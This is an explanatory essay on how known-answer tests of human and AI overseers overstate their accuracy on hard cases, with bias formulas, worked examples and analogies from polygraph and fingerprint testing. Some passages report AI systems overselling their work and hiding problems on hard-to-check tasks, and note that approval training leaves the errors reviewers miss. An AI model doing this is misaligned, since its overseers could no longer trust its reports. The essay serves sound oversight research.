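# Why known-answer test items overstate overseer accuracy on the hardest cases

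## What does a known-answer test measure about an overseer?

An overseer is a person, an AI model or a combination of the two that judges whether an AI system's output is acceptable. Before relying on an overseer, a developer wants to know how often its verdicts are right, and the usual way to find out is a known-answer test. A tester collects outputs whose correct verdicts the tester already knows, asks the overseer to judge each one without seeing those verdicts, and counts the matches. Each of these outputs is called a known-answer item.

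Developers then use the score to predict how the overseer will do on outputs that nobody has judged for certain. But testers can build known-answer items only where somebody can establish the answer, and an overseer may do best on those items. If so, the score is subject to a selection effect, meaning it is distorted because the items measured differ systematically from the items of interest.

An item's ground truth is the correct verdict on it, whether or not anyone knows that verdict. A tester scores the overseer against an answer key, which is the set of verdicts the tester treats as ground truth, and those verdicts can be wrong.

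### Who oversees AI, and what the verdicts decide

Human raters shape much of how chatbots behave. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how this works in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters rank alternative outputs by a criterion such as harmfulness, and the developer pools the rankings where several raters saw the same output. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, on the pooled rankings so that it can score any output, and further trains the original model to produce outputs that score well. The reward model can therefore learn a rater's mistake and apply it to every similar output. Coyne notes that developers check their raters either by how much they agree with one another or against "gold-standard" labels that the developers wrote themselves, which makes the labelled outputs known-answer items.

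Expert reviewers do a different job, usually later. For example, software engineers read AI-written code before it goes into a product. According to MIT Sloan, this is becoming less workable as systems produce more code than any one person can audit, and the code often ships anyway.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied AI judges of computer-using agents, which are AI systems that operate a web browser, a phone or desktop software on a user's behalf. The team needed roughly 800 human hours to settle the verdicts on 1,019 agent runs, or about 47 minutes a run. Training can require millions of such verdicts, so developers use AI judges instead of people.

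Release decisions also rely on overseers. Graders produce many of the safety scores that OpenAI publishes for new models, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* warns that graders and datasets change over time, so older scores are not directly comparable with new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions more broadly that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. When an overseer misses a model's failures, the model's record looks the same as if it had none.

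### A test with 100 outputs

Suppose a model has answered 100 programming questions. The tester has run the code and knows that 80 answers are right and 20 are wrong. Two overseers, A and B, must each pass or fail every answer by reading it, without running the code. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes a similar experiment from Leike's time at OpenAI, in which people judged code without being allowed to run it.

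| | A passes | A fails | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 right answers | 78 | 2 | 72 | 8 |
| 20 wrong answers | 8 | 12 | 2 | 18 |

Overseer A gives the correct verdict on 78 of 80 right answers and 12 of 20 wrong ones, so its accuracy is 90%. It passes eight wrong answers, which are false acceptances, and fails two right answers, which are false rejections. The tester divides each count by the number of outputs on which that mistake was possible. The false acceptance rate is 8/20, or 40%, and the false rejection rate is 2/80, or 2.5%.

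Overseer B is also 90% accurate, but it accepts 2 of the 20 wrong answers and rejects 8 of the 80 correct ones, so its false acceptance and false rejection rates are both 10%. A developer who ships whatever the overseer passes would ship 86 answers under A, eight of them wrong, and 74 under B, two of them wrong. For most safety purposes, A's errors are more dangerous. A false rejection leads to some rework, whereas a false acceptance puts a faulty answer into use or, during training, rewards the model for producing it.

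The accuracy figure hides the difference because it blends the two rates according to the mix of outputs in the test. If *w* is the share of wrong outputs, then

accuracy = 1 − *w* × (false acceptance rate) − (1 − *w*) × (false rejection rate).

When *w* is small, an overseer can approve most of the wrong outputs and lose very little accuracy. This happened in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), where 14 language models judged AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The judges typically recognised over 96% of the valid feedback and caught under 25% of the invalid feedback, but only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be about 91% accurate, while one that approved everything would be 92.5% accurate.

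The problem remains with stronger judges and a more even mix of failed and successful runs. In the data that Sun and colleagues collected, where 57% of the runs were failures, accuracy was 87.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 87.4% for GPT-5. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 19.7% of the failed runs, and GPT-5 passed 12.1%. GPT-5's strictness also led it to reject 13.2% of the successful runs, compared with 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

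Small tests also add uncertainty. Overseer B accepted two of 20 wrong answers, or 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32%. A larger test would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct a selection effect. Testing an overseer on a thousand easy items would measure its accuracy on easy items very precisely without improving the estimate of its accuracy on hard ones.

### Where the answer key comes from

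Testers obtain their verdicts in several ways:

- An automatic check: a program runs the code, or compares a final answer with a stored one.
- Expert agreement: several qualified people judge the item separately, and the tester keeps the verdict they share.
- A later outcome: the forecast comes true or it does not.
- A planted error: the tester puts a mistake into an output and so knows that it is there.
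- A more capable judge: somebody who knows the subject better than the overseer supplies the verdict.

Leike expects automatic checks, outcomes and better-informed judges to become scarce as AI systems take on harder work, because many questions have no outcome that anyone could safely wait for and at some point no human expert will know better. He suggests planting errors instead, but concedes that it is hard to make them resemble natural ones.

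None of these methods guarantees that the key matches the ground truth. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a study of AI agents that do more than their users asked, checks three AI judges against human verdicts on ten runs each. One judge had to decide whether an agent had edited files when the user had only asked a question. It agreed with the humans on seven of the ten runs. In the other three, the agent had changed only comments or documentation, which the judge counted as an edit and the humans did not. The researchers concluded that the humans had misread the rubric, and they kept the judge's stricter reading. If they were right, as they may well have been, a tester who only counted matches would have wrongly recorded three errors for the judge. The researchers say that ten runs per judge can reveal substantial miscalibration but cannot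 pin down an error rate.

### Hard to solve and hard to check

A sudoku takes a long time to solve but little time to check, because anyone can confirm that no digit repeats in a row, column or box. It has high solving difficulty (how hard it is to produce a correct answer) and low checking difficulty (how hard it is to tell whether a given answer is correct). Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) contrasts the sudoku with a diet of bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose the diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

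An overseer has to check answers, but ratings of a test problem's difficulty often describe how hard it is to solve. A set of problems that are very hard to solve may therefore be an easy test of an overseer if wrong answers are easy to spot. How hard an answer is to check also depends on who is checking it. Wei points out that anyone with the answer key can check the answer to a competition mathematics problem, and that good test cases make code quick to check. In a known-answer test, only the tester has these aids.

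Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, holds that evaluation is generally easier than generation. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and shoppers can choose between phones they could not build. He allows for exceptions, including some from cryptography. The principle gives some reason to hope that overseers can keep up with systems more able than themselves, but an answer can be easier to evaluate than to generate and still be too hard for a given overseer to evaluate.

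Tasks also differ in whether a correct verdict is well specified. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, using terms that Leike discussed in his newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem* in November 2024. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

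Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of saying whether a picture contains a bus, which people do reliably although they would struggle to write down the rule. Checking a proof is a crisp task, but a long proof can exhaust its referees. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without evidence for it. Experts writing an answer key at the time would have agreed on the wrong answer.

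### The argument in three premises

The case against taking a known-answer score at face value runs as follows:

1. Testers know the answers mainly where checking is easy.
2. Overseers err mainly where checking is hard.
3. So an overseer's score on known-answer items exceeds its accuracy on the hard cases.

The hard cases, called frontier items, are at or beyond the limit of what the overseer can judge reliably. Premises 1 and 2 are empirical, and either could be false for a particular test. Premise 3 is an inference from them.

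Decent evidence supports premise 1. Wei observes that virtually all the popular AI benchmarks of the past decade have agreed answers that are quick to verify, and he thinks a benchmark without them would struggle to catch on. *Benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that HCAST, a set of software tasks for measuring what AI agents can do, leaves out fuzzy tasks because they are hard to grade, so its scores may overstate the agents' abilities. The post is about AI capability, not overseers, but the filter is the same. In his 2023 talk, Leike wanted real-world test tasks that humans cannot judge unaided but that have a ground truth for measuring progress, and he called the conflict between these requirements "the whole problem".

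How many items the filter removes depends on how much effort the tester will put into establishing ground truth. Sun and colleagues put in a good deal, and deliberately included open-ended tasks that no rule-based program could grade. Even so, only about 800 of roughly 1,500 candidate instructions survived their screening for ambiguity and other faults, and they later discarded some runs with quality problems instead of forcing a verdict. Many of the discarded items were presumably just defective, so the losses are not a count of missing hard cases, but they do show where hard cases could drop out.

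Premise 2 need not hold, although it sounds almost true by definition. A careless or lenient overseer also errs on easy items, and an ordinary known-answer test will expose those errors. Sun and colleagues found that two-thirds of their AI judges' mistakes were incomplete tasks passed as successes, and this weakness showed up plainly on items with known answers. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, however, reports that AI systems oversell their work and play down problems mostly on larger tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. This means more of the wrong outputs occur where checking is hard, but it does not by itself establish that overseers miss them there.

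The inference to premise 3 also assumes that the tester and the overseer find the same items hard, which may not be true. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing non-experts on tasks that an expert can judge easily, or using research problems whose solutions appeared after an AI model's training data ends. In both cases, the tester knows an answer that the overseer would have trouble confirming, which weakens the link between an item having a known answer and being easy for the overseer to check.

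Where the link holds, the damage extends to any calculation that uses the overseer's measured error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider an AI judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Given a model that is right half the time, this judge will pass 60% of its answers. The known error rates allow a correction:

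true share right = (share passed − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

With these numbers, the correction gives (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3 − 0.1) = 0.5, as it should. The error rates come from a set of items with human verdicts, and the correction assumes that the judge has the same rates on the new outputs. Lee and colleagues allow the share of right answers to differ between the two sets. The main form of their method still assumes that wrong answers are equally hard to spot in both, although they note that the same judge can have lower error rates on easier tasks.

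## How large can the overstatement be?

A plain accuracy score relies on the same assumption as the correction Lee and colleagues propose, and it is wrong when that assumption fails. The size of the error depends on whether the overseer does better on checkable items, those whose ground truth someone can establish at a cost the tester will pay.

### The bias as a covariance

For an item drawn at random from all those an overseer will judge, let *C* be 1 if the overseer's verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *V* be 1 if the item is checkable and 0 if it is not. The overseer's true accuracy is E[*C*], the average of *C* over all items. A known-answer test built from the checkable items measures E[*C* | *V* = 1], the average of *C* over those items alone.

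The product *CV* equals 1 only when an item is both checkable and correctly judged. Dividing the share of such items by the share of checkable items gives the test score:

E[*C* | *V* = 1] = E[*CV*] / P(*V* = 1).

Now subtract the true accuracy from both sides. Since E[*V*] is the same as P(*V* = 1),

E[*C* | *V* = 1] − E[*C*] = (E[*CV*] − E[*C*] × E[*V*]) / P(*V* = 1) = Cov(*C*, *V*) / P(*V* = 1).

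The covariance on the right is the share of items that are both checkable and correctly judged, minus the share expected if the two properties were unrelated. If the overseer is right more often on checkable items, the covariance is positive and the score is too high. For a given covariance, the overstatement is larger when fewer items are checkable.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, uses the same identity to study surveys in which people choose whether to answer. The identity is algebraic, so it holds regardless of how the items came to be checkable. But it requires trustworthy records, which for an overseer means an answer key that matches the ground truth.

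Meng also uses it to show how little a large sample helps. Survey data from the 2016 US presidential election suggested a correlation of only about −0.005 between reporting one's vote and voting for Donald Trump. Even with a correlation that small, 2.3 million answers would estimate Trump's support about as accurately as a random sample of 400 people.

### An example with 1,000 items

Suppose an overseer judges 1,000 items in three bands of difficulty. The numbers below are invented, and the fractions are averages over many such tests.

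| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Overseer's accuracy | 97% | 85% | 60% | 89.7% |
| Correct verdicts | 582 | 255 | 60 | 897 |
| Checkable share | 80% | 40% | 5% | 60.5% |
| Checkable items | 480 | 120 | 5 | 605 |
| Correct verdicts on checkable items | 465.6 | 102 | 3 | 570.6 |

The known-answer score is 570.6/605, or 94.3%, which overstates the true accuracy of 89.7% by 4.6 percentage points. The identity gives the same gap. The covariance is 0.5706 − 0.897 × 0.605, or about 0.028, and dividing it by 0.605 gives 0.046.

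The overseer makes 103 mistakes per 1,000 items, while a developer relying on the test would expect 57. The overstatement is larger on the items the test leaves out. On the 395 uncheckable items, the overseer gives 326.4 correct verdicts, an accuracy of 82.6%, which is almost 12 points below its test score. On hard items, its accuracy is 60%, more than 34 points below that score.

Only five of the 605 test items are hard, so they barely affect the test score. If the overseer got every hard case wrong, its true accuracy would fall from 89.7% to 83.7%, but its test score would fall only from 94.3% to 93.8%. Scoring the five hard items separately wouldn't help much, because an overseer that got three of them right would have a measured accuracy of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 95%.

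By Meng's reasoning, the 605 items estimate the overseer's overall accuracy about as well as a random sample of 40 from the full 1,000 would, if the tester could determine the correct answers to all 40.

### What the bias does to a corrected score

The same mismatch can do more damage when a developer uses an overseer's error rates to correct other results. In Lee and colleagues' example, an AI judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Suppose those rates came from checkable answers, and that on harder material the judge passes 50% of wrong answers but still fails 10% of right ones. If a model is right half the time on the harder material, the judge will pass 70% of its answers. The correction then gives (0.7 − 0.3)/0.6, or 67%, when the model's true accuracy is 50%. This reduces the error only from 20 percentage points to about 17, but makes the problem look as if it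 has been dealt with.

The 0.6 in the denominator is one minus the sum of the judge's two error rates, a quantity known as Youden's *J*. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using error rates measured in the wrong setting produces a bias proportional to 1/*J*, so the bias is largest for weak judges. In one of Fiedler's simulations, the corrected comparison between two models was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

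Fiedler also found the problem in real data, using AI judges to mark two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.38 when marking one model and only 0.09 when marking the other. Applying the same error rates to both models could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. This mismatch was between models rather than between easy and hard items, but it enters the formula in the same way.

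Fiedler advises measuring *J* separately for each model before sharing error rates between them. A tester can't take a similar precaution with uncheckable items, because measuring *J* on them would require their ground truth.

### Selection by difficulty and selection by correctness

In the 1,000-item example, items are checkable because they are easy. Within each band, the overseer is just as accurate on uncheckable items as on checkable ones, so the score is too high only because the test contains too many easy items. To correct for this selection by difficulty, a tester who knew every item's band could in principle weight the three accuracies by the number of items in each band, which gives 89.7% again.

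Selection by correctness is harder to deal with. It occurs when, among equally difficult items, those the overseer judged correctly are more likely to be checkable. Suppose the tester can establish the ground truth for 7% of the hard items the overseer got right, but only 2% of those it got wrong. There are still five checkable hard items on average (4.2 judged correctly and 0.8 judged wrongly). The overseer now appears 84% accurate on hard items, although its real accuracy is still 60%.

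The overall score rises only from 94.3% to 94.5%, so the tester gets no warning. Weighting the bands correctly now gives 92.1%, which is still 2.4 points too high. The tester's accuracy figure for the band that matters most is wrong, even though every item is in the right band.

This could easily happen if the overseer and the people writing the answer key share a blind spot. A mistake that fools the overseer may fool them too, or they may be unable to agree on the answer, and the item is then dropped from the test. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect more of this as AI systems take on research. Training a system to win human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. This is an argument about incentives, and they do not measure the size of the effect.

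They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. Their example is a research agent that writes a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden objective, and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Anyone could fix this in seconds, but a reviewer might not look for it because a human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake. A tester who sorted items by how complicated they looked could well put this one in the easy band.

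Statisticians draw a closely related distinction for missing data. Data are "missing at random" if, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, such as difficulty, whether a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. Selection by difficulty meets this condition when the difficulty ratings are good enough, but selection by correctness violates it. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a violation from labour economics. Economists see wages only for people who have jobs, and people turn down jobs that pay too little, so the unseen wages aren't a random selection.

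We cannot tell from the test results which kind of selection produced them. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, proves that no pattern in the observed data can refute the assumption that the unobserved data are missing at random. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, reach a similar conclusion about medical tests. They recommend investigating why results are missing, while accepting that some assumptions will remain unverified.

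One response is to record more about each item, such as its length, its subject and how long experts spent on it. The statistician Donald Rubin argued that the missing-at-random assumption becomes more plausible as researchers record more background variables. Dominitz and Manski reply that this may be true in a given case but has no general foundation, and that adding a variable can even make a true assumption false. Extra detail should help when it captures what makes mistakes hard for overseers to see. It won't help if the tester doesn't know what that is, which is rather likely if the tester has the same blind spot as the overseers.

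### Bounds that assume nothing about the uncheckable items

A tester who doesn't know why items are uncheckable can still work out the best and worst cases. Let *v* be the checkable share, *a* the accuracy measured on checkable items and *u* the unknown accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy is then

*va* + (1 − *v*)*u*.

Since *u* is between 0 and 1, overall accuracy must be between *va* and *va* + (1 − *v*). In the example, *v* is 0.605 and *a* is 0.943, so the overseer's accuracy is between 57.1%, if it gets every uncheckable item wrong, and 96.6%, if it gets them all right.

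The economist Charles Manski published the general form of these bounds in 1989. They began the field of partial identification, which studies what can be learned from data that don't determine a single number. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, the bounds can't rest on a mistaken model because they use only the evidence.

The width of the interval is 1 − *v*, the share of uncheckable items, which is 39.5 percentage points here. Testing more items of the same kind would reduce the sampling error in *a*, which is about two points either way for 605 items, but it would not narrow the interval. Narrowing it requires making more of the items checkable or knowing something about the uncheckable ones.

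The bounds also imply that the score can exceed overall accuracy by at most *a*(1 − *v*), or 37.3 points in the example, and can fall short of it by at most (1 − *a*)(1 − *v*), or 2.2 points. A high score can therefore overstate overall accuracy by much more than it can understate it.

The bounds are almost useless for frontier items. Only 5% of these items are checkable and the overseer gets 60% of those right, so its accuracy on all frontier items could be anywhere from 3% to 98%. Election polls have the same problem. Dominitz and Manski discuss a May 2024 poll in which 54.4% of respondents supported Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

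Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 had decided that the resulting values were too large to be useful. Manski thinks researchers should still report wide intervals when that is all the evidence supports, and then show how much each further assumption narrows them. The table does this for the example.

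| Assumption about the uncheckable items | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.1% to 96.6% |
| The overseer does at least as well as a coin toss, and no better than on checkable items | 76.8% to 94.3% |
| The overseer does no better than on checkable items, and at most 20 points worse | 86.4% to 94.3% |
| The overseer does exactly as well as on checkable items | 94.3% |

The true figure, 89.7%, lies within the first three ranges. The last assumption gives the most precise answer, but that answer is wrong. A developer makes this assumption by treating a known-answer score as the overseer's accuracy on all cases.

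The other assumptions need defending too. The assumption that the overseer does at least as well as a coin toss could fail on outputs that training has made persuasive whether or not they are right. The 20-point limit would need evidence about this overseer and this kind of work. Dominitz and Manski make the same point about polls, where past differences between respondents and non-respondents are a guide only if circumstances haven't changed much.

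A tester could avoid the difficulty by reporting accuracy on checkable items and claiming nothing about the others. This would be honest, but it wouldn't answer the developer's question. Manski criticises economists for doing something similar, and recalls the joke about the drunk who looks for his key under a lamppost because the light is better there.

### When the bias is zero or reversed

The score matches overall accuracy whenever the covariance is zero. This happens most simply when checkability is unrelated to difficulty and to the overseer's mistakes. If 60.5% of the items in every band were checkable, the test would have the same mix of easy, medium and hard items as the work, and the score would be 89.7%. Something like this might happen if an item were checkable only when a computer had happened to keep a complete log. It would also happen, apart from sampling error, if the tester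 drew items at random and paid whatever it cost to settle each one.

Selection by difficulty also doesn't bias the accuracy estimate if the overseer is equally accurate in every difficulty band, since the mix of items then makes no difference. Two opposite biases might cancel out, but a tester couldn't know that they had.

A test understates the overseer's overall accuracy when it contains a larger share of hard items than the work does. Suppose a tester settles the answers to 50 hard items and combines them with 100 medium and 50 easy ones. If the overseer has the same accuracy in each band as before, it will score 81.8%, about 8 points below its true overall accuracy. Developers who build tests out of difficult items may therefore be underrating their overseers on everyday work. Even so, the same score overstates the overseer's accuracy on hard items by almost 22 points.

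The score would understate accuracy on hard items as well only if the tester selected items that were unusually difficult even for that band. The tester might do this by keeping only the items that an earlier version of the overseer got wrong, which is selection by correctness in the opposite direction.

A test that understates accuracy can still hide a serious problem with false acceptances. Overseer A rejected 14 of the 100 programming answers, 12 of them rightly. If a developer investigates only those 14, Overseer A's measured accuracy is 86%, a little below the true 90%. Its false acceptance rate appears to be zero because nobody has checked the answers it passed, but the true rate is 40%. Stahlmann and colleagues describe the medical counterpart, partial verification bias, in which patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive test.

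### Is a high average enough?

A developer might accept all this and still be satisfied with the overseer. Hard items are only a tenth of the work in the example, and overall accuracy of about 90% may be good enough.

This is a reasonable position if all mistakes do about the same harm and the developer can correct them later. The total harm then depends only on the number of mistakes, whichever band they come from. The developer would still need to use the right average, 89.7% rather than 94.3%.

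It stops being reasonable when mistakes on hard items do more harm. Suppose a mistake does 1 unit of harm on an easy item, 5 on a medium one and 50 on a hard one. The overseer makes 18, 45 and 40 mistakes in the three bands, so the total harm is 18 + 225 + 2,000, or 2,243 units. Hard items account for 89% of that. A developer who worked out the average harm per item from the test, which has only two mistakes on hard items, would expect a total of about 338 units. The test therefore understates the number of mistakes by a little under half and the total harm by a factor of more than six.

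Harms like these can also reverse the choice between two overseers. We can compare the overseer in the example with one that is 89.7% accurate in every band.

| | Overseer in the example | Steadier overseer |
|---|---|---|
| True overall accuracy | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Known-answer score | 94.3% | 89.7% |
| Mistakes on 100 hard items | 40 | 10.3 |
| Total cost of mistakes | 2,243 | 731 |

A developer who relied on the known-answer score would choose the overseer whose mistakes do three times as much harm. Manski similarly criticizes medical trials, where the usual statistical tests fix the probability of an error regardless of how much the error would harm patients.

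The costs in this example are invented, and hard items do not always matter more. Two draft replies to a customer may be hard to rank because they are almost equally good, so choosing the worse one does little harm. If most of an overseer's hard items are like that, the average is a better guide than the calculation above suggests.

Bowkis and colleagues consider the opposite extreme, where the overseer has to judge an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate, based on a large body of research, of how likely it is that the next AI system is not scheming. In most fields, later experiments expose mistakes. But if this assessment is too optimistic, a developer may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error, and thousands of correct verdicts on routine items would not make up for it.

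## Have other fields found the same bias in their tests?

Polygraph examiners, fingerprint analysts and radiologists all make judgements that other people can only sometimes check, and researchers have argued for decades over whether the checkable cases are typical. They have found the bias in several forms, but in at least one careful study they looked for it and did not find it. In some cases the bias is probably in the opposite direction.

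### Confessions as an answer key

A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure and the electrical activity of the skin while an examiner asks questions. In the most common version, the comparison question test, the examiner mixes questions about the crime with vaguer ones about past misconduct, such as whether the suspect has ever lied to get out of trouble. A suspect who reacts more strongly to the questions about the crime fails. The examiner acts as the overseer, and a guilty suspect who passes is a false acceptance.

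To measure accuracy in real investigations, researchers need to know who was guilty, and they have usually relied on confessions. The psychologist William Iacono has argued since 1991 that this removes the examiner's mistakes from the data. Iacono (2001), in *Forensic "Lie Detection"*, explains how it happens:

1. Police tend to use the polygraph when they have little other evidence, so the case will probably go unsolved unless somebody confesses.
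2. Only suspects who fail face an interrogation afterwards.
3. A guilty suspect who fails may confess, which confirms the examiner's verdict.
4. A guilty suspect who passes has no reason to confess, so nobody discovers the mistake.
5. An innocent suspect who fails will rarely confess, and the police often stop testing other suspects, so this mistake stays hidden too.
6. Researchers then collect the cases with confessions, which are the ones the examiner got right.

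Researchers usually ask a second examiner to score the charts without knowing the facts of the case. Iacono points out that this doesn't help, because two examiners who read the same chart nearly always agree. The second examiner mostly repeats verdicts that the confessions have already shown to be correct.

In 1991 Iacono illustrated the argument with a thought experiment, which Charles Honts and Steven Thurber reprint and criticise in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019). In it, a polygraph is no better than a coin toss, and each of 800 crimes has one guilty and one innocent suspect. The police test the guilty suspect first in half of the cases, and they stop as soon as somebody fails. One in five of the guilty suspects who fail confesses, and nobody else does.

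On these assumptions, the police carry out 1,200 tests and get 600 wrong verdicts. Of the 300 guilty suspects who fail, 60 confess. In 20 of those 60 cases, the innocent suspect had already taken the test and passed, so the confession confirms that verdict too. Researchers therefore have 80 verified verdicts, all of them correct, even though the test is no better than chance.

Honts and Thurber object that no study has found the comparison question test to perform at chance, that few crimes have exactly two suspects, and that Iacono ignores all evidence except the polygraph. The first objection doesn't answer Iacono's argument, which was that even a worthless test could get a perfect score. The third matters more because if other evidence sometimes exposes a guilty suspect who passed, some of the examiner's mistakes will enter the data and the bias will be smaller.

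The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a milder example. Suppose 200 of 300 guilty suspects fail the polygraph and 100 pass. Police obtain confessions from 30% of those who failed (60 people) and 10% of those who passed (10 people). A study of the 70 confessed cases would find that the polygraph caught 60 of them, or 86%, when it caught only 67% of all 300 guilty suspects.

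The size of the bias follows a simple rule. Let *r* be how many times likelier a guilty suspect is to confess after failing than after passing. Then

odds of detection in the confessed cases = *r* × true odds of detection.

In the Council's example, *r* is 3 and the true odds are 2:1, so the odds in the confessed cases are 6:1. If the polygraph really caught 80% of guilty suspects, the odds would rise from 4:1 to 12:1, and it would appear to catch 92%. When *r* is 1, there is no bias. In Iacono's thought experiment, *r* is infinite because nobody who passes confesses. The bias comes from selecting cases by whether the polygraph was right, so sorting the suspects by difficulty would not remove it.

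Ruscio (2005), in *Exploring Controversies in the Art and Science of Polygraph Testing*, describes a study that did more than count confessed cases. In 1989, Murray reported its results for 552 criminal suspects.

| | Failed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Confessed | 104 | 0 |
| Cleared by another person's confession | 3 | 18 |
| Never verified | 132 | 295 |
| Total | 239 | 313 |

Murray counted the three known mistakes and claimed an accuracy of 99.4%, which is right only if all 427 unverified verdicts were correct. If we accept the confessions as true but assume nothing about the other suspects, the accuracy could be anywhere from 22% to the 99.4% Murray claimed. Ruscio adds that a coin toss might have scored as well by this method, since most of the suspects were probably guilty and many of those who "failed" the toss would have confessed under pressure.

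### Are the confessed cases really easier?

These examples show that the bias can be large, but not that it usually is. The National Research Council found only seven field studies of the polygraph that met its minimum standards. Their median accuracy score was 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median for 52 laboratory datasets was 0.86. Laboratory experimenters decide who is "guilty", so they don't need confessions, but their volunteers have little to lose and the conditions are unusually clear-cut. The Council concluded that the polygraph does better than chance and that both kinds of study most likely overstate its accuracy in real investigations, but it did not measure by how much.

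Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2002) tried to test for the bias directly in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?* They reasoned that if selecting cases by confession favors easy ones, guilty suspects who confessed should have clearer charts than guilty suspects identified through other evidence. From 3,349 examinations by the US Army's criminal investigators, they took 177 guilty suspects who had confessed and 61 who had not, but whose guilt had been established by other evidence, such as a urine test or a surveillance tape. A computer rescored every chart so that an examiner's expectations could not influence the result.

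The average scores of the two groups did not differ significantly. Krapohl and colleagues' test statistics imply that the computer detected about 76% of those who confessed and 77% of those who did not, counting inconclusive charts as errors. The smaller group had only 61 people, so the data are compatible with a difference of around 12 percentage points in either direction. A bias as large as the one in the Council's example looks unlikely for these cases, but a modest one could have gone unnoticed.

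The comparison also leaves out guilty suspects who were never caught. If a failed polygraph leads detectives to look harder for other evidence, both groups will contain too many people who failed. Krapohl and colleagues had some protection against this, because the Army investigated alongside the polygraph tests instead of waiting for the results. They limit their conclusion to agencies with similar practices, and accept that confessions may still distort less careful studies.

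Krapohl and colleagues also review earlier work, which is mixed. A 1988 study of US Secret Service cases found that suspects who had confessed had scores about 20% more deceptive than suspects whom examiners had judged deceptive without confirmation. Both groups were well past the threshold for failing, so Krapohl's team calls the difference trivial. But everyone in the unconfirmed group had failed, so this comparison could not include a guilty suspect who passed.

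Iacono and Christopher Patrick instead looked at Royal Canadian Mounted Police cases in which nobody confessed after the polygraph, and searched the police files for later confessions. The polygraph had been right only 57% of the time for suspects whom these confessions cleared. Iacono and Patrick could not calculate the same figure for guilty suspects, because the police had generally stopped investigating once somebody failed the test.

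Honts thinks this result is an outlier, and partly disputes the answer key. One suspect failed the polygraph when asked if he had stolen a diamond ring, then admitted that his brother had stolen it and that he had sold it. Honts says Patrick and Iacono counted this as a polygraph error, but he thinks the test correctly detected an intention to deceive.

### Fingerprint tests and blind testing

Fingerprint examiners compare latent prints, the marks people accidentally leave at crime scenes, with prints from known individuals. Accredited laboratories generally have to test their examiners regularly, and many buy the tests from Collaborative Testing Services. The company knows who left each print, but its prints may be easier to compare than those from real cases. On one 2018 test, 91% of participants got a perfect score.

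For *How Do Latent Print Examiners Perceive Proficiency Testing?* (2019), Kelley, Murrie and colleagues surveyed 322 examiners who took the company's August 2017 test. On scales from 0 to 10, the examiners gave the prints an average of 4.27 for difficulty and 6.97 for similarity to their casework. Software graded the image quality of each print from 0 to 100, and no print scored below 60.

The examiners tended to find an item harder when it seemed more like their casework, although the correlation was only 0.30. Items with lower image quality also seemed more realistic. Kelley and colleagues conclude that the test was easier than casework. That is plausible, but the reported ratings don't measure how hard casework is. The average similarity rating of about 7 suggests that the examiners found the test reasonably lifelike.

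The Houston Forensic Science Center instead slips mock evidence into its examiners' normal workload without telling them which cases are tests. *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) analyses about two and a half years of results from 376 prints in 144 cases. The prints' average image quality was 53.4, lower than that of any latent print in the 2017 commercial test.

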